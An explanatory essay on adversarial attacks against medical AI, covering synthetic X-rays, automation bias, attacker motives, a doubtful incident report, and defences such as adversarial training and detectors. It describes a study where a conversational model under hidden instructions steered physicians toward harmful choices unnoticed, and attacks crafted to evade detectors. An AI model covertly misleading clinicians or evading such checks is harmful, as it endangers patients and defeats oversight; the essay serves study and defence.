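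False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital, where few images, if any, are fake. Suppose one mammogram in 10,000 is a forgery. The best of the five radiologists rejected about 6% of genuine images. That rate would produce roughly 600 false alarms for each forgery, and the radiologist would still have a 29% chance of missing the forgery. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the burden of checking false alarms may be acceptably low. That seems unlikely unless the hospital already has a reason to suspect particular images.

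By 2026, a forger no longer had to train a network to fake a chest X-ray. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two general-purpose image generators to make X-rays that showed one of four conditions, such as pneumothorax. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, identified 56% of the X-rays made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those made from a description and a real, normal X-ray. They wrongly rejected 8% of genuine X-rays. The method that starts with a real X-ray is closer to evidence tampering because it uses a real person's anatomy. However, the study did not test whether a radiologist who had the same person's earlier X-rays would accept the result.

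Doctors in ordinary practice would not be looking for fakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries. Before they were told that some of the X-rays came from ChatGPT, only 41% noticed. Once they knew, they correctly identified 75% of images as real or fake on average, and again experience made no difference. The fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually clean fractures. According to JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal, the radiologists interpreted the medical findings with about 92% accuracy on both real and fake X-rays, so skill at reading X-rays did not expose the fakes.

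### When the image is genuine and the AI is wrong

Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch evasion attacks because the model's answer won't match what the image shows. But this assumes that the model's answer doesn't influence how the doctor reads the image.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested that assumption in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. In their experiment, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

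When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got only 19.8% right, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced group 45.5%. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of real products, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate may not have exaggerated the effect, though, because readers who notice frequent mistakes should trust the suggestions less.

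*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time. The readers resisted false alarms much better, and in healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, they were right more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%).

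If this small study is representative, an attacker who hides a disease from the model has a better chance of misleading the doctor than one who causes a false alarm. A false alarm gives the doctor a particular spot to inspect. When the model marks nothing, the doctor has to search the whole image and may search less carefully.

False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

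A doctor can also read the image correctly and still choose the wrong treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee doctors who saw wrong AI estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI.

Some agreement with a wrong AI is coincidence, because doctors and models can find the same cases difficult. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this by also generating AI suggestions that physicians never saw. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same error in 57% of consultations if they had seen it and in 40% if they had not. The difference was not statistically significant. Reporting only the 57% would have greatly overstated the AI's influence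 on the physicians.

None of these experiments used adversarial examples, and doctors might find the errors those cause easier to overrule. A model that hasn't been attacked tends to fail on difficult images, whereas an attacker could make it miss a large, obvious pneumothorax. A radiologist who looked at that X-ray at all would probably see the collapsed lung. But a careful attacker would choose a subtle case, in which the doctor is more likely to rely on the model.

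Training doctors to be critical of AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Since every physician had taken it, the trial can't show how much the course helped.

Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer to an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. But Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable too.

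### An adviser with instructions to mislead

A conversational system can argue for a wrong answer and respond to objections. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would resist a system that was trying to mislead them. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other serious neurological conditions. The physicians made diagnosis and treatment decisions in anonymised cases with help from an AI model.

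Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards the correct option and the other towards a harmful one. Experts had agreed on the correct and harmful options beforehand. The study covered 2,485 decisions that the model was instructed to influence.

| Outcome | Model told to help | Model told to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
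| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Experience did not clearly protect physicians from the misleading model. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with it, 141 reported nothing unusual. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

The effect is very large, but the comparison is between a helpful adviser and a malicious one. Physicians working alone might have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time and correct ones less than 83% of the time, so the helpful adviser probably accounts for part of the difference. The physicians also worked from anonymised records, so they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague at the bedside.

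Barrit and colleagues gave the model its instructions directly, as Yang and colleagues did in their tests of malicious instructions, and did not manipulate any scan, patient record or training data. The experiment therefore shows how a compromised model could affect expert judgement, but not how easily an outsider could compromise one. A dishonest supplier could give a model such instructions, but someone who could only hide a sentence in a referral letter would have less control over the conversation.

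A compromised classifier would be even harder to recognise, because it gives a doctor only a score to judge. Suppose a radiologist sees 50 cases of pneumothorax a year and the hospital's classifier normally misses 10% of them, or five in an average year. Three or seven misses would not be unusual, so if a backdoor hid two more cases, the radiologist would have no reason to suspect anything but bad luck.

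Doctors can overlook much larger failures. Sánchez describes a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Nobody had attacked this model. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how well it worked overall. To measure that, a hospital would have to compare the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses across many patients.

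### When human review protects patients

Human review is most useful when the image is genuine, the disease is visible and the doctor reads the image before seeing the AI's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred to the AI more often if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. However, reading the image first takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% compared with having two radiologists read each one. It also raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Returning to two independent human readings would give doctors more chances to catch an attack, but on these figures it could also mean finding fewer cancers.

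A doctor can't check some AI predictions by looking at the patient, such as the risk of death predicted by the questionnaire system that Liu attacked. Other systems work without a doctor. Sánchez describes one for diabetic eye disease that gives its result without a specialist reading the photographs.

To notice tampering, a doctor needs information that the attacker has not altered. Zhou and colleagues note that a doctor can use a patient's earlier images and history to detect a scan that someone has replaced entirely. A small change to the patient's real scan is harder to find this way, because the rest of the anatomy still matches and a nodule that was absent a year ago could be a real new cancer.

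Further tests are more likely to expose an added cancer than a removed one. A doctor who sees a large nodule will order another scan or a biopsy, and the biopsy should find no cancer. By then the patient has feared cancer and perhaps had an invasive procedure. Mirsky and colleagues warn that an attacker could imitate a nodule's growth, so a follow-up scan from the same compromised network might appear to confirm the cancer. When an attacker removes a cancer, the doctor sees nothing on the scan that calls for another test, and the disease may go untreated until it causes symptoms.

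## Who could carry out an attack, why would they, and has anyone done it?

In their 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues looked for likely attackers among the people who already supply medical software with data. A US clinic that charges for each service earns more when an insurer approves a claim, and the insurer saves money when it refuses one. Software handles many of these claims using information that the clinic prepared. A drug company would be in a similar position if regulators let an algorithm measure whether the company's treatment works.

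### Billing codes chosen to pass the check

Clinics were tailoring their claims to insurers' checks long before anyone attacked a medical image classifier. They bill for a more expensive service related to the one they provided, which is known as upcoding. Some doctors exaggerate the time a patient spent under anaesthetic. In their 2018 study of three diagnostic models, Finlayson and colleagues cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011.

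Other adjustments involve no false statement. Metabolic syndrome, a combination of conditions such as high blood pressure, obesity and abnormal blood fats, had its own billing code, 277.7. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, recommended on its website that doctors leave this code off claims for patients with obesity and bill for the separate conditions instead, because insurers would probably refuse to pay.

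Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the effect with two versions of one claim. The insurer rejects the version that lists metabolic syndrome, obesity and heart disease. It pays when the clinic replaces the code for metabolic syndrome with separate codes for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high triglycerides (another blood fat). Every code on the second claim is true, and the advice may have helped patients get care, but the clinic chose the codes to influence the insurer's decision.

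In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson writes that this arguably already counts as an adversarial attack, though a technically boring one. Clinics find the profitable combinations by guesswork, since insurers give them little feedback. Hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician each year on billing, and Finlayson knew of some providers investing in software to optimise their claims. A program that searched thousands of truthful combinations for the one that pays the most would speed up what billing staff already do.

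A doctor could also change a patient's risk score by rewording the notes. Some insurers use risk scores to refuse prescriptions for opioids. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs the painkiller oxycodone and types in phrases known to lower the score. In their illustration, a model rates a patient with "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse" as high risk and the same patient with "lumbago and chronic alcohol dependence" as low risk.

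### From codes to images

A dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could try to prevent such fraud with the mole classifier that Finlayson and colleagues imagined. They expected dishonest clinics to start by submitting photographs of other patients' moles, and to add invisible noise to the photographs only once the insurer could check whose mole each one showed.

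Drug trials offer larger rewards. The group's 2018 study cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion for individual cancer drugs four years after approval. If a regulator accepted a classifier's measurements of tumours, the company running the trial could add noise to the scans taken after treatment so that the measurements showed the tumours shrinking. It could even publish the scans, because they would look normal. Some companies might do this for the money, and others to rescue a borderline result for a drug they believed would save lives.

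Insurers might cheat too. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a rule that an insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could add noise to photographs of mild cases so that the classifier would miss the disease.

All these people have motives, but they also need access and a reason to prefer this method. Gilmer and colleagues proposed asking whether someone with the same aim would choose an easier method. All six candidates in the table could choose an easier one.

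| Possible attacker | Access needed | Possible gain | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The images and codes that the clinic already submits, and a similar model to practise on | Payment, or treatment that an algorithm would refuse | Upcoding, or sending the most favourable of several photographs |
| Insurer | Images on their way to a classifier that someone else runs | Fewer treatments to pay for | Stricter rules, or refusing claims and paying only those who appeal |
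| Trial sponsor | Images taken after treatment, and a similar model | Approval of a drug | Leaving out patients who did badly |
| Patient | A photograph or questionnaire that the patient submits | An insurance payment or a prescription | Lying about symptoms, or submitting a fake picture |
| Outside intruder | The hospital's network, and a similar model | A ransom, or harm to a particular patient | Stealing or locking the hospital's data |
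| Insider at a supplier | Training data, parameters or hidden instructions | A bribe, or revenge on an employer | Selling confidential data |

Clinicians are the most plausible attackers because they prepare the images and don't have to break into a computer system. They would still need a model similar enough to the insurer's to design the attack on, and attacks often transfer poorly between models trained on different data. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could make another company's classifier report disease in every patient, without editing any files, by fixing an adversarial patch to the camera lens. But anyone who looked at the photographs would see the patch, and a clinic where every patient tested positive would soon attract attention.

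Patients have less opportunity to carry out an attack because they rarely handle their own scans. A patient who wants to deceive an insurer can now generate a picture instead. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* describes altered and entirely synthetic photographs in other kinds of insurance claims, such as pictures of car crashes and receipts. SAS sells fraud-detection software, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent.

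An outside intruder has the most work to do for an uncertain reward. Mirsky and colleagues showed in a real hospital that an intruder could intercept a scan, but a criminal who gets that far can instead use ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks. In 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, which provides laboratory services to the NHS. Scroxton's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (2026) reports that they also stole patients' data.

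Finlayson thought it unlikely that people would use adversarial examples to injure patients. The *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* points out that methods for hacking pacemakers had existed for more than a decade, yet few people seemed motivated to use them. The comparison is convincing for attacks meant to hurt one person, because a false diagnosis does harm only if doctors believe it and act on it. It is less convincing for data poisoning, which could affect many patients at once, or for blackmail, where the attacker may only have to prove that tampering is possible.

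### Why not submit another patient's image?

The main objection to the mole scenario is that a clinic able to alter a photograph could instead replace it with a real picture of a melanoma, which any good classifier should label as melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues replied in 2018 that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could detect a substitute by comparing it with the same patient's earlier images, or by searching its records for an earlier submission of the same picture. Neither check would detect adversarial noise, which leaves the patient's distinctive features in place.

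Dental insurance provides some evidence for the first half of this prediction. In a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Pearl AI Computer Vision Breakthrough*, the dental AI company Pearl reported that one provider had submitted the same patient's full set of X-rays 18 times and that several others had used identical X-rays for patients of very different ages. Substitution was common enough for Pearl to build software that now flags duplicates and near-duplicates. Pearl says it has found thousands of cases of repeated images, according to *How AI is being used to stop dental insurance fraud* in Becker's Dental, which names Liberty Dental Plan among the insurers involved.

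The second half of the prediction, that fraudsters would then turn to adversarial noise, is much less certain. A search for duplicates only finds images that the insurer has seen before, so a dishonest clinic could use a fresh one. Comparing an image with earlier ones fails for new patients and for new moles, which have no earlier photographs. A clinic could also tamper with evidence by painting decay onto the patient's own X-ray, which would keep the features that identify the patient. Unlike adversarial noise, this could also convince a human reviewer, and it would not depend on which model the insurer used.

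Finlayson and colleagues make a better argument about borderline cases. If experts disagree about a mole, a reviewer who sees the altered photograph can't say that the classifier was wrong. A clinic could alter only such cases and collect payment for nearly all of them. Adding noise is also less risky than swapping or forging the image, which someone could discover by comparing the picture with the patient. The altered picture still shows the patient's real mole, and the doctor can defend the diagnosis.

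But cherry-picking also works best in borderline cases. Suppose a classifier approves 40% of photographs of an ambiguous mole, depending on the angle and lighting. If the results were independent, a doctor who took five photographs would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting at least one approved. The real chance would be lower because photographs of the same mole resemble one another, and the doctor would need some way to test them first. Still, cherry-picking leaves no altered file for an investigator to find, whereas adding adversarial noise would be overt fraud, as the *Science* article acknowledges.

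### Do insurers and regulators use image models now?

Finlayson conceded in the 2019 FAQ that attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic at the time, because he could not find any insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. Some have since started using them, most clearly in US dentistry. According to Anthem's *We're adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing*, the insurer began using software to compare dental X-rays, gum measurements and dentists' notes with the rules of its plans in 12 states. Anthem calls this "augmented intelligence" because people can oversee it and intervene.

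Other insurers buy such software from specialist companies. MIT News names Guardian and Delta Dental among the users of Overjet, which analyses dental X-rays. According to Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform*, Overjet's AI automatically approves claims that meet an insurer's guidelines and marks up X-rays for the insurer's staff.

Human oversight in dentistry does little to stop false approvals. *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy*, a press release from another supplier on InsuranceNewsNet, explains that a qualified clinician must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on clinical grounds. This rule protects patients from wrongful refusals, but it doesn't cover the approvals a dishonest dentist wants. Insurers receive too many claims to review them all by hand, so they usually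 make spot checks. If an altered X-ray passes the automated check, a person may never look at it.

Dentists may also be able to test an attack in advance. Overjet (2025) sells practices a tool that analyses X-rays before they submit a claim, and reports up to 21% fewer refusals, which it attributes to better documentation and coding. That use is legitimate, but a dishonest dentist could run several versions of an X-ray through the tool and submit the one in which it finds the most decay. This would work better the more closely the dentist's version of the software resembled the insurer's.

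In Dentistry33's *Q&A*, one dentist alleges that insurers use AI readings of X-rays to refuse crowns and to reclassify difficult tooth extractions as simpler ones. The allegation doesn't involve altered images, but it illustrates why an insurer would have little use for adversarial noise. An insurer that chooses the software and sets its cut-offs can reduce payments directly.

Drug regulators have also accepted an image model, AIM-NASH, which scores fat, inflammation and scarring in biopsies from patients with MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed in 2025 to accept evidence from the tool in applications for new drugs. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers selecting patients for a trial and measuring its results. In December 2025 AIM-NASH became the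 first AI tool that the FDA had qualified for use in drug development (FDA, 2025).

A sponsor could not rely on fooling AIM-NASH alone, because a pathologist examines the whole slide and accepts or rejects each score. However, EMA accepts the tool's readings with only one pathologist to verify them, while these trials usually used a consensus of three. That pathologist might defer to the AI on borderline slides, as doctors did in the experiments on automation bias. EMA also requires the model to stay unchanged, which prevents anyone from poisoning it through later retraining but means that a slide alteration that fools it once should keep working.

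The 2019 concession is therefore out of date for dental claims and partly out of date for drug trials, but it may still hold for the mole scenario. In medical insurance more broadly, software does make decisions, but not necessarily by reading images. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot programme in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. An 83-year-old man with a painful spinal condition needed a steroid injection as part of a planned procedure. His doctors applied three times, adding documents after the first refusal, but Medicare refused each time. After the third refusal, he learned that an AI had made the decision.

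### Attack or justified workaround?

Suppose those doctors had tried a fourth time, putting the same facts in words the software was more likely to accept. Under the broad definition of an adversarial example, they would be attackers if the software had been right to refuse, but if it had been wrong, they would have helped it reach the right answer.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, bases an objection to the *Science* article on this difference. Attacks and workarounds both change a model's input, but an attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while a workaround corrects a wrong one. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know the right answer, and in medicine often nobody does. Slee concludes that measures against attacks will also penalise workarounds and leave doctors less room to use their judgement.

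Workarounds are common wherever software takes over decisions. Slee cites research by the legal scholar Jennifer Raso on welfare offices in Ontario, where an automated system began deciding what clients could receive. Caseworkers learned to enter information so that the decisions matched their own understanding of clients' needs and the law. Slee also objects to treating doctors as the likely attackers, because that adopts the insurer's point of view in a dispute where both sides are trying to get their way.

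This second complaint is only partly fair. Finlayson and colleagues included the doctor with the opioid patient, who is using a workaround in Slee's sense, and they accepted that the advice on metabolic syndrome may have served patients. Their 2018 study also had an insurer as the attacker. But the *Science* article discusses dishonest clinics far more than dishonest insurers.

Slee's main argument is right about a single ambiguous case, but weaker when an investigator can examine many cases together. After a surgeon removes a mole, a laboratory can usually tell whether it was cancerous. Suppose a dermatologist altered the photographs of 200 moles that the classifier had rated benign, and the insurer then paid for their removal. If the laboratory found cancer in 60 of them, the dermatologist was correcting serious mistakes, but if it found none, the alterations mainly earned money. If it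 found, say, five cancers, people could still disagree about how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to find one cancer. The investigator would also have to know which photographs the dermatologist had altered.

Slee's objection is much harder to answer for opioid prescriptions, because no laboratory test can establish whether a patient needed the drug. An insurer could instead judge how the doctor sought approval. A doctor who appeals against a refusal discloses the disagreement that a hidden pattern in the file would conceal. A rule against hidden alterations would still let honest doctors object openly.

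Such a rule is fair only if appeals work. Slee quotes an older article on doctors and insurers that reports a suspicion that some insurers routinely refuse claims because they know many doctors won't have time to appeal. The man in Knowles's report made three requests without success. If open objections fail this often, more doctors will look for covert ways to object, and people will be less likely to blame them.

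### Has anyone attacked a diagnostic model in real care?

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where two of them worked, added that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research in any field. As of December 2026, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using an evasion attack, a poisoned dataset or a hidden instruction against a diagnostic model in patient care.

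One website, AI Security Wire, describes such a case in its *Incident Report* (2026). An attacker supposedly broke into the system that passes chest X-rays to an AI at an NHS trust in the east of England. Over about six weeks, the attacker supposedly added one universal perturbation of at most 4/255 to between 340 and 400 images so that the AI would miss disease. The report says radiologists reviewed every case, which limited the harm.

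The story is technically possible, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The report names neither the trust nor the supplier, and no hospital, regulator or established news organisation seems to have confirmed it. The site's feed, AI Security Wire (2026), lists eight other posts from a nine-day period in May 2026 but not this one, and it names no authors. The technical details are also hard to reconcile. The attack was meant to make the AI confident that patients were healthy, which would push its scores towards 0. But according to the report, the supplier noticed the attack because scores had moved to the middle of the range. That could happen if the attack had largely failed, but the report describes systematic misclassification.

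The closest confirmed cases are simpler frauds. In January 2021, a US federal court affirmed that a dentist in New Mexico had altered digital X-rays to defraud an insurer, according to Dentistry Today. This tampering happened in real care, but nothing suggests that the dentist was trying to fool a model. The reused X-rays that Pearl found are similar, since most of those providers may have expected nobody to check the images.

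The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary model error, and hospitals already expect some errors. Proving that it was an attack would usually require the original image and someone with a reason to compare it with the altered one. If an insurer caught a clinic cheating, it might treat the case as billing fraud and never examine how the images had affected its software.

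Hospitals also do not publicly disclose many of the incidents they discover. NHS trusts investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data from 2021 onwards but referred only 409 (14%) to the privacy regulator, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). Many of the others may have been too minor to report, and none of these figures concerns attacks on AI. Even when an attack is well known, its full extent can take years to become public. Scroxton reports that another NHS trust confirmed only in 2026 that it had lost patient data in the 2024 attack on Synnovis.

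Still, the lack of publicly known attacks is some evidence that there haven't been many, though its strength depends on how often attacks become public. If one attack in 50 became public, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that nobody had heard of any after 50 attacks, and less than a 2% chance after 200. A few dozen attacks would then be compatible with the public record, but several hundred would not. If only one attack in 1,000 became public, even several hundred could easily have gone unnoticed.

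## Which defences work, and what do regulators require?

According to Dong and colleagues, most early medical research on defences tried either to train models that withstand altered images or to detect such images before diagnosis. Hospitals can also use ordinary computer security, such as encryption and passwords, to keep attackers away from their images and training data. The best choice depends on the attacker, because these security measures can't stop a clinic from altering the photographs it submits.

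### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ], where no pixel changes by more than ε.

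The attacker looks for the permitted change δ that maximises the loss on a given image, and the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise this worst-case loss across the training set. Developers cannot find the worst change exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with PGD. They attack a batch of training images, adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and then compute new attacks for the next batch, because the adjusted model has different weaknesses. With ten PGD steps per batch, training needs roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

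The linear example with 50,176 pixels helps explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy. The worst change to an image moves that model's score by ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights, and the model stops using pixels that help only slightly. But many such pixels together can show a real sign of disease, so the model may get worse at diagnosing clean images.

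Han, Nebelung and colleagues measured this trade-off on knee MRI scans, CT images of lung tumours and 191,027 chest X-rays. Changes of at most 0.01 easily misled an ordinary chest X-ray model but only slightly reduced the performance of an adversarially trained one. On clean images, adversarial training significantly reduced the AUROC for the MRI and CT scans. The reduction was smaller for the X-rays, probably because there were far more of them.

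The researchers then found a way to avoid most of the loss. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard range. Clean and attacked images produce different ranges, so the researchers gave the network a separate set of these layers for each kind of image and shared all the other parameters. Models with this dual batch normalisation did not differ significantly from ordinary models in AUROC, sensitivity or specificity. The exception was pneumonia, on which the adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable, possibly because only 2.4% of the X-rays showed the disease. On 22,433 X-rays from another source, the new model was also slightly worse than the ordinary one at detecting three conditions, including an enlarged heart.

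A hospital would have to choose which set of layers to use without knowing whether someone had altered the image. In the researchers' analysis, the loss was smooth around each image with the adversarial layers but not with the clean ones. The accuracy may therefore come from the clean layers and much of the protection from the adversarial ones. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, tested the method on slides of kidney cancer. It protected the network, but no better than ordinary adversarial training did, and the AUROC on clean images was no higher (0.946 against 0.954).

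Adversarial training also works best against the kind of attack used in training. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained a ResNet on PGD images and tested it with AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. AdvDrop's success rate was 56 to 69% against the ordinary network and 69 to 76% against the adversarially trained one.

Dual batch normalisation can also make maps of the pixels that most influenced a model more useful to radiologists, even if nobody attacks the model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate such maps from 0 for useless to 5 for pointing clearly to the disease. On chest X-rays, the average rating was 0.6 for the ordinary model and 2.7 for the one with dual batch normalisation.

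### What lost accuracy would cost patients

Whether the protection justifies the loss in accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. In an invented example, a group of hospitals runs 100,000 chest X-rays a year through a classifier, and 2,000 of them show a pneumothorax. An ordinary model detects 90% of these and misses 200, while an adversarially trained one detects 88% and misses 240, so the defence causes 40 extra missed diagnoses a year.

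Suppose an attacker tries to hide cases that the model would otherwise have detected, and the attack always works on the ordinary model but only 30% of the time on the adversarially trained one. The defence then prevents 0.7 missed diagnoses per attack, so it would need to face about 57 attacks a year (40 / 0.7) to prevent as many as it causes. Radiologists would correct some of the model's errors, but the break-even number would stay the same if they corrected the same share of those caused by attacks and those caused by the defence. No such attack has been publicly confirmed in patient care, so on these figures the defence would probably do more harm than good.

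Adversarial training would be easier to justify if it reduced accuracy less. If the adversarially trained model detected 89.9% of cases, it would miss only two more than the ordinary model, and three attacks a year would be enough to justify using it. The results on dual batch normalisation therefore matter, if they hold up. An insurer might also accept a larger loss of accuracy than a hospital, because thousands of clinics have a financial reason to cheat, but any extra wrong refusals would harm patients.

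### Do vision transformers resist attacks?

Some networks may resist attacks without being specially trained to do so. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared a ResNet with a vision transformer. They trained both on slides from 897 patients to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, then tested them on 249 patients from another source. The table gives the AUROC under white-box PGD attacks.

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
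|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Without adversarial training, the transformer was clearly more robust than the ResNet. A larger convolutional network with more pretraining was about as vulnerable as the ResNet, so neither size nor the amount of pretraining seems to explain the difference. The transformer's gradients were smaller, so each small change to a pixel had less effect on its loss. With adversarial training, however, the ResNet did slightly better than the transformer on this task.

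Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust", but their own figures do not support this. At the largest budget in their table, PGD succeeded on 50% of images against the ResNet and 14% against the transformer. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that budget is less than half a grey level, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round the change away.

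At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded on 64% of images against the ResNet and 61% against the transformer, so the transformer's advantage almost disappeared. The researchers consider attacks of this size less relevant because people might notice them. But they tested no budgets between 0.0015 and 0.1, and many other studies use budgets in that range, from 1/255 to 8/255.

Later results suggest that the advantage disappears within that range. Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked two convolutional networks and a vision transformer with budgets of 0.001 to 0.01. PGD and a similar method changed the models' answers for 93 to 100% of images. The pathology foundation models that Wang, Yang and colleagues fooled with a single noise pattern are also vision transformers. Choosing a transformer may therefore help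 against the smallest changes, but it does not replace other defences.

### Why detectors fail against attackers who know about them

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to reject altered images before diagnosis. Ma and colleagues' detectors were almost perfect against standard attacks. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. When PGD changed each pixel by up to 0.004, about one grey level, the best detector separated altered from clean images with 100% accuracy for CT and mammograms and 90% for MRI. The detectors often missed smaller changes, but those also reduced the classifier's accuracy less.

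Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On mammograms, detection raised the classifier's accuracy from 50% to 76%, while adversarial training raised it to 67%. On MRI scans, adversarial training did better, with 88% accuracy compared with 74% for detection. But the comparison favours detection because it leaves out the attacked images that the detector rejected. Those images still need a diagnosis, so detection protects the patient only if a doctor then reads them.

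The attacks in this study targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both at once by choosing δ to maximise

*L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) − λ · *D*(*x* + δ).

*D* is the detector's estimate of the probability that someone has altered the image, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can use PGD to follow its gradient as easily as the classifier's. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used attacks of this kind to get past ten published detectors.

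Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim in their October 2026 paper that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their detector. The detector has no second network to fool. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to an image and measures how much the classifier's score changes. It repeats this eight times and takes the median change. The noise should barely change a clean image's score, but it should move an attacked image's score back towards the right answer. The detector flags the image if the median change exceeds a threshold, normally set at two standard deviations of the changes seen in clean images.

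Across three kinds of images, three networks and four attack methods, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These figures exclude failed attacks and images that the model had misclassified before the attack. When the researchers included them for one chest X-ray model, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked images.

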